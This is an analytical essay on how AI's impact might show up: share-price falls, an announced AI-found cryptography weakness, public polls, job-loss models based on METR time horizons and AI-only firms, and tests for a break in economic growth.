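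Mathematicians' work has changed, and so have students' expectations of it. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, angered an audience of about 150 people at Berkeley, many of them students, by warning that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect the profession to survive by valuing understanding and judgement over the number of theorems proved. They propose that departments rely less on papers when hiring and more on talks and discussion, since a model can now produce a decent result within an hour.

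Mathematicians have already begun to adapt in small ways. In August students at the California Institute of Technology announced a "Mathathon", in which teams would spend 40 hours using AI to attack open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that, by one organiser's count, 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it and 2,000 people applied to take part. By late September the two sides had agreed on a different event, focused on finding clearer proofs of old results.

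Etingof and Gerovitch also argue that mathematicians could not go back to the old way of working even if AI progress stopped today. If they are right, mathematics has passed a turning point. Historians may well date it to the whole period from mid-2025 to late 2026 and treat 8 September as the day most people noticed.

### Two falls in share prices

On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The stated trigger was R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that rivalled the best American models, apparently at a much lower cost. Investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips.

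DeepSeek had released R1 a week before share prices fell, and had published its low figure for training costs in December. Its app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store only just before the crash. The date of the crash therefore shows when investors started paying attention, and is a poor guide to when the technology improved.

Nvidia regained more than 40% of the loss the next day. Its shares passed their pre-fall level in June. In July it became the first company worth $4 trillion, and the feared drop in demand for chips had still not happened.

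The fall in software shares a year later had a different cause and lasted longer. At the end of January 2026 Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude Cowork agent handle legal and other office work. On 3 February a group of American software shares tracked by Goldman Sachs fell about 6%, and the legal and news publisher Thomson Reuters fell about 16%. Bloomberg put the day's losses across software, finance and related industries at about $285 billion. Investors feared that customers would use AI agents instead of paying for software subscriptions. The shares had already been falling for months, and they did not rebound strongly as Nvidia's had. At the end of February they were still well below their level at the start of the year.

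A large fall in price can follow from a small change in expectations. In the simplest model of a share's value:

price = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − expected growth)

With a required return of 8% and expected growth of 5%, the share price is 33 times the dividend. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4.4%, the price is about 28 times the dividend, a fall of 17%. So a cut of only 0.6 percentage points in expected long-run growth is enough to cause a drop as large as Nvidia's.

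Economists estimate the effect of news on a share price by subtracting the change that the overall market's movement would explain. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell about 1.5% on the day of the DeepSeek crash. If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the index, the market explains 3 percentage points of Nvidia's 17-point fall, and the news explains the other 14. This understates the effect of the news, because Nvidia was one of the largest companies in the index and caused much of its fall. The Dow Jones index, which gives Nvidia little weight, rose that day. This suggests that investors saw the threat as confined to a few companies.

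Share prices are therefore useful for dating a change in investors' expectations and for identifying the companies they think are exposed, but they cannot show that those expectations are correct. On 12 February 2026, shares in the freight broker C.H. Robinson fell about 15% after a tiny company that used to sell karaoke machines announced an AI tool for freight. The fall is good evidence that investors were nervous, but it reveals little about the future of freight brokers. Prices also do not register a change when it happens if investors already expected it. Finding out whether AI is replacing software would require several years of data on subscription renewals and sales.

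### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Ma's *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026), in Fortune, called it a rare joint statement. The companies withheld their methods, and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US government wants everyone to adopt.

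The announcement partly meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was rare, and sudden for the public. Nobody reported any harm, but the definition also covers events that reveal possible future harm, as the companies' warning did. The announcement fits poorly with the requirement that the harm fall on a definable area or community, because almost everyone who uses the internet depends on cryptography.

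It clearly fails the requirement that policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards, and the companies gave their explanation three days later. This order let officials and companies prepare a remedy and a reassuring message before anyone else could respond, whereas after an oil spill the public sees the damage on television before officials have decided what to say.

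An announcement without visible damage could still hold the public's attention. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but also saw no immediate threat. Bitcoin's price fell sharply. In Birkland's later terms, the announcement is a "potential" focusing event, and it will take months to know whether it changes what legislators and companies do.

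The clearest effect so far is on the two companies. They had planned to move their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. This will take money and effort, so it is better evidence that they take the problem seriously than the wording of the statement. If other organisations follow, the result may be a large and expensive change that most people never notice because it prevented the harm.

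### What voters worry about

In a poll that AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was moving too fast, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, which Our World in Data cites in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

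Few of these people can be reacting to harm they have suffered themselves. Nobody has experienced a threat to human survival from AI, and the measured effects on jobs are concentrated among young people in certain occupations, who are far fewer than 64% of adults. Most of the concern must come from other sources, such as news reports, other people's accounts or people's own use of chatbots. That doesn't make the concern unreasonable. People also learn about pandemics and wars mainly from the news, and it is reasonable to worry about a future harm before experiencing it.

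On 3 November Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, by CNBC's count. According to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), they sided against the data centres almost everywhere. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution, which affect a particular town whatever its residents think of AI. A new data centre comes closer to Birkland's definition than a poll about AI in general, because it threatens harm to an identifiable community and residents can point to the site.

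These votes are weak evidence of national public opinion. Places that hold such a vote probably already have organised opponents, and some voters were judging a building that did not yet exist. A resident who wants lower electricity bills may not object to AI at all.

The polls and votes can't show how much of the concern comes from experience. A better test would be to survey people before and after a data centre opened nearby and compare them with similar people elsewhere, much as Feigenbaum and Gross compared towns with and without a telephone cutover.

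### A cluster of outages in November

News about AI can also lead people to blame it for unrelated events. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the failures drew attention to AI. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

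Unrelated failures can easily cluster. If large outages happened independently, at an average of one a week, most weeks would have none, one or two, but there would be about a one in six chance of at least one week with five or more in a given year. Over several years, a week like the one in November becomes likely even if nothing connects the failures. People would remember the bad week and look for its cause without trying to explain the quiet weeks.

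AI played an indirect part in at least one of the failures, according to the US director of national intelligence, who attributed the agency's outage to hurried repairs. Organisations have been racing to fix security flaws that AI has found, and a rushed repair can break a system. Other outages may have started the same way, but finding out requires an investigation of each one, and many people will have decided on the cause before investigators publish their results.

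## How steady progress in AI could cause a sudden loss of jobs

AI has so far changed American employment slowly, mostly through employers hiring fewer young people. But even steady improvement in AI could cause abrupt job losses if many employers found at about the same time that it had become good enough, or cheap enough, to replace people. Tests of what AI can do mostly suggest gradual change, so the better argument for sudden change comes from competition between firms.

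### Crashing waves and rising tides

Researchers at MIT FutureTech describe two ways AI could take over tasks. In a crashing wave, AI goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding within a short time, and the people who do those tasks have little warning. In a rising tide, AI gets somewhat better at almost every task each year.

To find out which is happening, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, started from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. They kept the tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time, turned them into short written assignments, and collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation scored the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A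 score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. Across 6,648 tasks and 60,845 scores, the models scored 7 or more in 60% of cases and 9 in 27%.

Participants also estimated how long each assignment would take a person, so the researchers could fit a curve of success against task length:

log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(time a person needs)

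The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and α sets the overall level of success. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The researchers estimated a slope of −0.27, much shallower than the −1.08 they got from data published in 2025 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, mostly on software tasks.

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The table combines these figures with the two slopes.

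| | MIT survey | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.27 | −1.08 |
| Success on a task ten times longer than one with 60% success | 53% | 34% |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 2.7 months | 3.6 months |
| Time for success on a given length of task to rise from 25% to 75% | about 6 years | about 2 years |

The last row is calculated from the slope and the horizon's growth rate. A horizon that doubles every 2.7 months grows about 22-fold in a year, which is 1.34 on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying that by the slope of 0.27 gives a yearly gain of 0.36 in log-odds. Going from 25% to 75% success requires a gain of 2.2, which takes about six years. METR's horizon grows about tenfold a year, which at the steeper slope gives a yearly gain of 1.08. The METR column is only a rough guide because it combines a slope from 2025 with a pace from 2026 that METR measured partly on different tasks.

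The horizon therefore grows faster in the MIT survey, even though success on any given length of task rises only a third as fast. This is because a small gain in success moves the 50% point a long way on a flat curve. Mertens and colleagues warn about this and prefer to quote the yearly rise in the success rate, which was 8 to 10 percentage points. Even METR's curve implies a change over two years, so neither curve by itself is evidence that AI will take over an occupation within a month.

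If progress continues at the same pace, by 2030 AI will complete 88% to 97% of the survey's tasks well enough to need no edits. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because the growth in computing power may slow. But the newest model they tested dates from August 2025, so the survey leaves out more than a year of fast progress. A rising tide could also do a great deal of harm, because although people would have several years' notice, they would have few kinds of office work to move to.

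AI's average performance can also rise smoothly while its performance on particular tasks changes abruptly. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that when METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Someone whose job consists mainly of one such task could see AI go from useless to reliable with a single new model, even if the average across all tasks rose only slightly.

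### Why METR's curve is steeper

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. The subject alone does not explain METR's steep curve, since computing occupations in the MIT survey had a slope of only −0.29. Mertens and colleagues also tested two other explanations for the difference. Leaving out the shortest tasks barely changed the slope of METR's curve. Errors in workers' time estimates could explain the flatter MIT curve only if the typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5.

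A more likely explanation is that METR's tasks contain more steps that depend on one another. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes ten steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never. Getting each step right 99.9% of the time would raise its success on the 100-step task from 37% to 90%. A gain in reliability can therefore greatly improve results on tasks of one length while making little difference to much shorter ones.

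The MIT assignments had fewer such steps because the researchers had to keep them short. Each was about 150 words long and included all the necessary information, and the models could write no more than 700 words in reply. Real work that lasts a week usually involves opening files, testing things and asking colleagues, none of which fits that format. A "long" assignment in the survey may therefore have been only slightly harder for a model than a short one, so the flat curve is good evidence about written answers but weaker evidence about whole jobs.

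METR's tasks leave out parts of real work. Its contractors and the AI agents both start without the background that an experienced employee has, and METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day. METR has recently added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

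The horizons are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in February 2026 METR put one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates of the growth rate are more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

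The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A fast-rising time horizon may partly reflect models progressing through tasks of similar difficulty.

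AI companies' own records suggest that the horizon for real work is much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates of METR's horizon at 80% reliability. The estimates were 33 and 41 times longer than the internal figures for the same models. Naam derived the estimates from a different set of test scores, so the exact ratios are doubtful. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's agents can complete research tasks with 80% reliability only if the tasks would take a person about 12 minutes or less.

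Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If this figure and the 12-minute one describe the same kind of work, success at OpenAI falls with task length about as steeply as in METR's tests, but from a much lower level. In real research, the curve could then be as steep as METR's, but agents would become able to do tasks of any given length later.

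### When AI-only firms compete with human ones

Tests of individual AI models do not show how AI would change the firms that employ people. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) present a mathematical model of that change, built at Google DeepMind. They stress that its results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts.

The model separates competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding and writing, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others. Human teams can beat an AI that is better than each of their members. In the paper's example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Output needs both skills, so each has a competence of only 1.8 alone. A balanced team averages 5 on each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 3 on both would be more competent than either person alone but less competent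 than the team.

Output per worker also depends on the size of the firm:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

Here L is the firm's competence, m is the number of workers, human or AI, and y is their average coordination ability. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term is the loss from meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting goals, which keeps growing with size as long as y is below 1. Output per worker is highest when one more worker would add as much through the middle term as they would lose through the last:

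1.75/(1 + m)² = (1 − y)/(1 + m)

Solving for m gives the best size, m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1.

| Coordination ability (y) | Best number of workers or AI copies |
|---|---|
| 0.48 | 2.4 |
| 0.68 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The best team size grows slowly at first and then very quickly as coordination improves. Raising coordination from 0.75 to 0.90 adds about ten workers, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds more than 150. Imas and colleagues cite coordination estimates of 0.48 to 0.68 for today's teams of AI agents, though these ignore the time a team saves by working in parallel. They chose the constant 1.75 to make the example concrete, so the sizes in the table are illustrative.

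An AI that is twice as good at every task makes a firm more productive but does not make a larger firm worthwhile, because the formula for a firm's best size does not include competence. Ordinary tests of AI measure individual skill, so they could miss the improvement in coordination that matters most.

Imas and colleagues use the example to show how steady improvement can cause either gradual or sudden job loss. In the gradual case, AI gets better at tasks but coordinates slightly less well than the best human coordinators. A firm that employs both people and AI replaces its human specialists little by little. Their number falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero as AI's task skills rise from 3 to about 3.3. (The model allows fractions of a worker.)

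In the sudden case, AI's task skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves from 0.80. Twelve specialists work in human-only firms, and all of them keep their jobs until AI's coordination reaches about 0.85. AI-only firms can then produce more cheaply, so the human-only firms close and all twelve specialists lose their jobs. A manager in a mixed firm can replace people one at a time, but a human-only firm that cannot match a rival's price loses its customers and closes.

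As AI coordination improves, unemployment in the model may first rise slowly within mixed firms and then jump when AI-only firms take over. Several years of gradual change would therefore not rule out a sudden change later.

This result depends on the example's strong assumptions that all human-only firms face the same costs, customers care only about price, and firms can enter a market freely. Real firms' costs differ, and some customers would pay more to deal with a person. These differences would spread the closures over a period whose length depends partly on how fast AI gets cheaper.

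### Price thresholds

In a simplified version of the model with one type of worker, human-only firms survive as long as:

output per person ÷ lowest wage people will accept > output per AI copy ÷ cost of running a copy

Suppose a person in a human-only firm produces ten units a day, an AI copy in an AI-only firm produces two, and people will not work for less than $200 a day. The human firms survive until a copy costs less than $40 a day to run. AI could therefore eliminate these jobs by getting cheaper, without becoming more capable. Allen described a similar threshold for the power loom.

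In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests had been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of doing a particular job falls at the same rate, the time until AI matches a worker's wage is:

months = 12 × ln(AI cost ÷ wage) ÷ ln(13)

A system that costs ten times as much as a worker would cost the same as the worker in about 11 months. A year after that, it would cost a thirteenth as much. An employer who reasonably rejected the system as too expensive in January might find in December that it costs no more than the worker.

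The faster the price of AI falls, the closer together in time employers reach the point where using it is worthwhile. Because wages and other costs differ, some employers might find AI worthwhile at three times the price that others would pay. If the price falls 13-fold a year, it drops from the highest of these thresholds to the lowest in about five months. With a threefold yearly fall, this would take a year.

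In the model, workers would get some warning, because pay falls before jobs disappear. In the example, a person produces five times as much as an AI copy, so while human-only and AI-only firms compete in the same market, the human wage is five times the cost of running a copy. A worker earns $500 a day when a copy costs $100 a day, and $200 when it costs $40. Any further fall ends the job. At Epoch AI's rate, the fall from $100 to $40 would take a little over four months. Few employers could cut pay by 60% that quickly, so many would probably dismiss people or close before wages fell that far.

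Computing is only part of what an employer pays for, however. Someone usually has to check the AI's work and redo what it gets wrong. If a person takes over each failed task at full cost, AI saves money only when:

computing cost + checking cost < success rate × wage

If an AI succeeds at 60% of tasks and checking its work costs 20% of the wage, using it saves money only when computing costs less than 40% of the wage. Even if computing were free, the employer would still pay 60% of the old wage bill, with 20% going to checking and 40% to redoing failed work. Cheaper computing alone therefore cannot eliminate these jobs, and the AI would also have to become more reliable or easier to check.

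Mertens and colleagues also point to the cost of connecting AI to a firm's own information and systems. This cost could be hardest on small firms, which have fewer tasks to spread it across. The 13-fold fall in the price of reaching a given test score therefore probably overstates how quickly the full cost of replacing a worker falls.

### Tasks that depend on one another

AI can do part of a job cheaply without replacing the person who does it. Udinmwen reports that agents at OpenAI succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company's research as a whole will probably speed up less than these measures suggest, because research has many potential bottlenecks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six recent models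 met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

These gaps are a good reason to expect job losses later than test scores suggest, but the losses could still be sudden. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that take equal time and must all be done. If AI takes over nine, a worker can spend the whole day on the tenth and produce ten times as much. The employer may need fewer people, but still needs some. Once AI can also do the tenth task, the employer needs none. The earlier progress may have looked harmless, as a telephone company's years of preparation did before a cutover that took minutes.

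Jobs rarely divide so neatly, and employers often add new tasks as old ones disappear. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) expects more disruption within jobs than between them. Workers whose tasks change may find that unpleasant too, but they still earn a wage.

### Rising demand

An employer whose workers become more productive can cut staff or sell more. If AI doubles output per worker and customers buy 50% more, the employer needs 25% fewer workers, but if customers buy three times as much, it needs 50% more. Berger thinks predictions about AI give too little weight to demand, and notes that software developers' share of American employment rose over the past year, even though AI has changed their work more than most.

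That is useful evidence against the idea that AI must quickly shrink any occupation it affects. It is consistent with young developers having poor prospects, because employers can hire more experienced people and fewer beginners. Demand can't always grow enough to preserve jobs, and it didn't when machines replaced hand spinners.

Higher demand protects workers only while producing more requires more of them. A firm that uses both people and AI may add more of each when it wins new customers, but an AI-only firm would run more copies of its AI. The argument that rising demand will protect jobs is therefore stronger when existing firms use AI as a tool than when they face AI-only competitors. Even in the model's most extreme case, some people remain employed alongside AI in small markets, because their low wages make them competitive.

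### Computing limits

If many employers tried to replace workers with AI at once, they would compete for the same computers. The price of computing would rise, and some employers would keep their staff until companies had built more data centres. This could spread job losses over several years instead of causing them all at once. The most capable systems already use large amounts of computing. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents.

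More efficient software loosens the limit by letting the same computers do more work. If each task needed a thirteenth as much computing after a year, existing data centres could do 13 times as many tasks of the same difficulty. But companies would probably use some of that capacity to run larger models or attempt harder tasks.

AI companies also need computers for experiments, but *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research at one company without computing holding it back. This is some evidence against the view that computing limits prevent any large gain, though Davidson thinks they could become important later. The company also has privileged access to computers, so its research is a poor guide to how much computing other employers will have.

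### Regulation

Laws can keep people in work that AI could do. For example, a rule that a licensed professional must sign a document requires a person however cheap AI becomes. But if one professional can sign what ten used to write, the rule protects only one of the ten jobs. Such a rule could also make the switch to AI more abrupt. If lawmakers removed it after employers had prepared to use AI, many could switch on the same day. The vote on Chinese tariffs in 2000 removed a similar legal obstacle, and factory closures followed quickly.

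Imas and colleagues say that regulation, limited capacity, rigid contracts and competition between AI providers would make a single giant AI firm unlikely in practice. Those obstacles would do less to prevent sudden job losses, because small AI-only firms would be enough to cause them, and a rule against monopoly would not affect firms that small. In the paper's example, the human firms close when AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, where the best size for an AI-only firm is roughly 11 copies of the AI.

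### Slow employers and fast newcomers

Employers often take years to adopt a new technology, even when it would save them money. Factory owners took decades to redesign their buildings around electric motors. Suppose AI became cheaper than workers for every employer in an occupation of a million people within five months. If those employers switched to AI at an even rate over ten years, the occupation would lose 100,000 jobs a year. The loss would be sudden only if employers were ready to switch when AI became cheaper. A recession could lead many of them to switch sooner.

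Berger expects AI to change work over "years and probably decades", through many separate transitions, some of them fast. On this view, translators might lose much of their work in one year and bookkeepers several years later, while national employment changed little. Berger offers this as an opinion and advises against trusting anyone's confident predictions, including Berger's own. The view fits the history of the telephone, in which the country as a whole changed slowly even though each town changed abruptly.

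The main weakness in the argument that slow adoption would prevent sudden job losses is that it doesn't apply to AI-only firms. A new company can organise its work around AI from the start, without persuading existing managers or retraining staff. It still needs customers, capital and a reputation, which are harder to get in medicine or banking than in simple online services. Imas and colleagues cite research finding that start-ups built around AI already employ 25% fewer people than comparable firms of the same age, although these start-ups still rely on people using AI.

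So far, AI and human firms have come closest to competing directly on online freelance platforms, where many people sell their work alone and customers can change supplier in minutes. Studies cited by Imas and colleagues found that after generative AI appeared, the number of jobs and freelancers' earnings fell, and the remaining jobs became more complex. Most employees are better protected than freelancers because their employer would need to reorganise before it could replace them, and its customers would need a reason to leave.

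## Whether AI would produce a visible break in economic growth

American gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the economy produces in a year, has recently grown by a little over 2% annually. Some researchers think AI could raise growth to 20% or more, which would be an unmistakable break. In a large survey that ended in February 2026, the median economist expected about 2.5%. The figures up to late 2026 show no break, though a large change in AI inside a few companies might not show up in GDP.

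### What "transformative AI" means

Transformative AI usually means AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

Because that leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI could satisfy in any of three ways:

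- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of all wages, at a cost similar to a person's.
- It could be a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that becomes the main driver of the transition itself.

The test about jobs depends on what AI can do, whether or not employers have adopted it. AI could therefore pass the test years before GDP growth changed.

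The comparison with the Industrial Revolution also sets a lower threshold for growth than one might expect. On Crafts and Mills's figures, British growth per person rose only from 0.27% to 1.03% a year. The same increase in percentage points would take growth today from 2% to less than 3%, although the same proportional increase, nearly fourfold, would take it to about 7.6%.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, divide the idea of transformative AI into three levels. All three require practically irreversible change, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. "Narrowly transformative" AI would change one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI would affect most areas, as electricity did, and would probably raise productivity across the economy. "Radically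 transformative" AI would change the main measures of human progress as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Only the radical level clearly requires a historic break in growth. Nuclear weapons changed relations between great powers without such a break, and factory electrification raised productivity growth only after decades. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone caution that the levels need not arrive in order, so a radical change might come without an earlier, smaller one as a warning.

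### Growth rates and doubling times

Researchers who want a firmer threshold usually state it as the time an economy takes to double:

years to double = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

| Growth a year | Years to double | Size after ten years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 1.4 |
| 7% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 19% | 4 | 5.7 |
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 |

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted a model to estimates of world output over two million years and found three periods of roughly steady growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the model's doubling time for industry is 6.3 years. In each new period, output grew more than a hundred times faster than in the one before. If another change followed the same pattern, output would double about every two weeks.

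Hanson's model also estimates how abrupt each change was. The move to farming was sharp because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. The move to industry was gradual because better farming released workers for factories and factories made better farm tools. By analogy, AI would cause a sharper break if it mostly competed with the existing economy for resources than if it mostly made existing firms more productive.

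The two-week figure deserves little weight. It is based on only a few past changes, and a slightly different model that fits the data almost as well gives a range of about 18 days to four years. Hanson's preferred model predicted that the industrial mode would become dominant around 2020, with growth heading towards 12% a year. But the actual doubling times that the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists in *Hyperbolic growth* reached a low of 15 years in 1975 and have since lengthened to more than 20. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new, faster mode within a century.

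The ancient data are also poor. In the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a contributor who has modelled this history doubts that we can learn more about it from advanced statistics than from informal argument.

In 2018, Christiano proposed a test that depends less on ancient history. The test is whether world output will double over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He expected that it would, and called this a "slow takeoff". Even a slow takeoff would mean four years of growth averaging about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

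The test concerns how much warning governments would have. If output took four years to double before it doubled in one, they would see extraordinary growth figures before the most extreme change arrived. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies the same ratio to the past, identifying any doubling more than four times as fast as every earlier one. It reports one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another in the preceding six thousand years, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. In Christiano's list, no doubling since AD 1 took less than a third as long as the one before.

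Steady progress in AI could still fail the test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI's output could grow very quickly for years while remaining a tiny part of the economy. A reply posted under it calculates how quickly, assuming that AI can replace people completely, so that total output is AI's output plus human output, and that human output stays constant.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins (rest of economy = 100) | Growth of the whole economy in the four years before |
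|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200 | 185% |
| 3 | 100 | 98% |
| 4 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 12.5 | 12.5% |

If AI's output triples every year, the economy almost doubles over the four years before it first doubles in a single year, and a little ordinary growth in the rest of the economy would complete the earlier doubling. If AI's output grows tenfold every year, the economy grows by only 12.5% over those four years, or about 3% a year, and then doubles in the next. In that case, someone watching only GDP would have little warning, even though AI's output had been growing at the same rate throughout.

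### Nordhaus's tests

The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs than growth itself. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether improvements in computing might push growth past a point after which it keeps accelerating. In simplified form, the model behind the tests is:

output growth = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

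Effective capital means machines and software, adjusted for improvements in quality, and α is the share of income that goes to their owners. If labour does not grow and effective capital grows by 10% a year, output grows by 4% when α is 0.4 and by 8% when α is 0.8. Higher output then pays for more machines, so capital grows faster too. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year once α passes about 0.8.

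Whether α rises depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour and firms then use over 10% more of it relative to labour, the elasticity is above 1, and capital's share of income rises. If the elasticity is below 1, cheaper computing reduces capital's share, and growth slows towards the pace set by human labour.

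Even with an elasticity of 1.25 and computers improving by 10% a year, the simulated economy took about 70 years to reach explosive growth. For most of that time, an economist tracking only GDP would have seen little unusual. Nordhaus therefore proposed six tests, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has updated some of them. The table gives the lab's results as of 1 July 2026.

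| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's update |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Unclear | Dropped, as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Weak yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped, because the ratio could move either way |
| Computers and software become a larger share of capital | Weak yes | Two measures mild, one strong |
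| Official figures miss fast productivity growth | No | Dropped until better data exist |

Both signs that Nordhaus found were moving very slowly. Extending the rise in capital's share put a singularity at about 2100, give or take 20 years, and extending the trend in information capital's share put it more than a century away. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the 2021 paper, likewise reports that a singularity is unlikely before 2100. But a slow trend could speed up later, and Nordhaus's data predate generative AI.

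The lab added other measures, including interest rates and electricity generation, bringing the total to twelve. Six are neutral, four show mild evidence of transformation and two show strong evidence. The researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation". They count a measure as at least mild evidence if it falls in the top fifth of expected values, so about two of the twelve would qualify by chance if nothing had changed and the measures were independent. Six qualify, but several of the measures overlap.

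Both strong results also continue trends that began long before ChatGPT. The lab compares current values with each trend's 2010 level, so a steady rise since then counts as evidence even if it never sped up. Haver Analytics, a data company, reports that labour's share of business income fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, but that AI had not reduced it further by early 2026. Output and productivity growth, which should respond most directly to AI replacing labour on a large scale, have not changed.

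### Explosive growth and bottlenecks

The argument for explosive growth is that AI could restart a feedback loop between output and ideas. For most of history, higher output supported a larger population, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. If AI could do research, higher output would pay for more computers to run it, and the additional research would raise output again without the wait for children to grow up.

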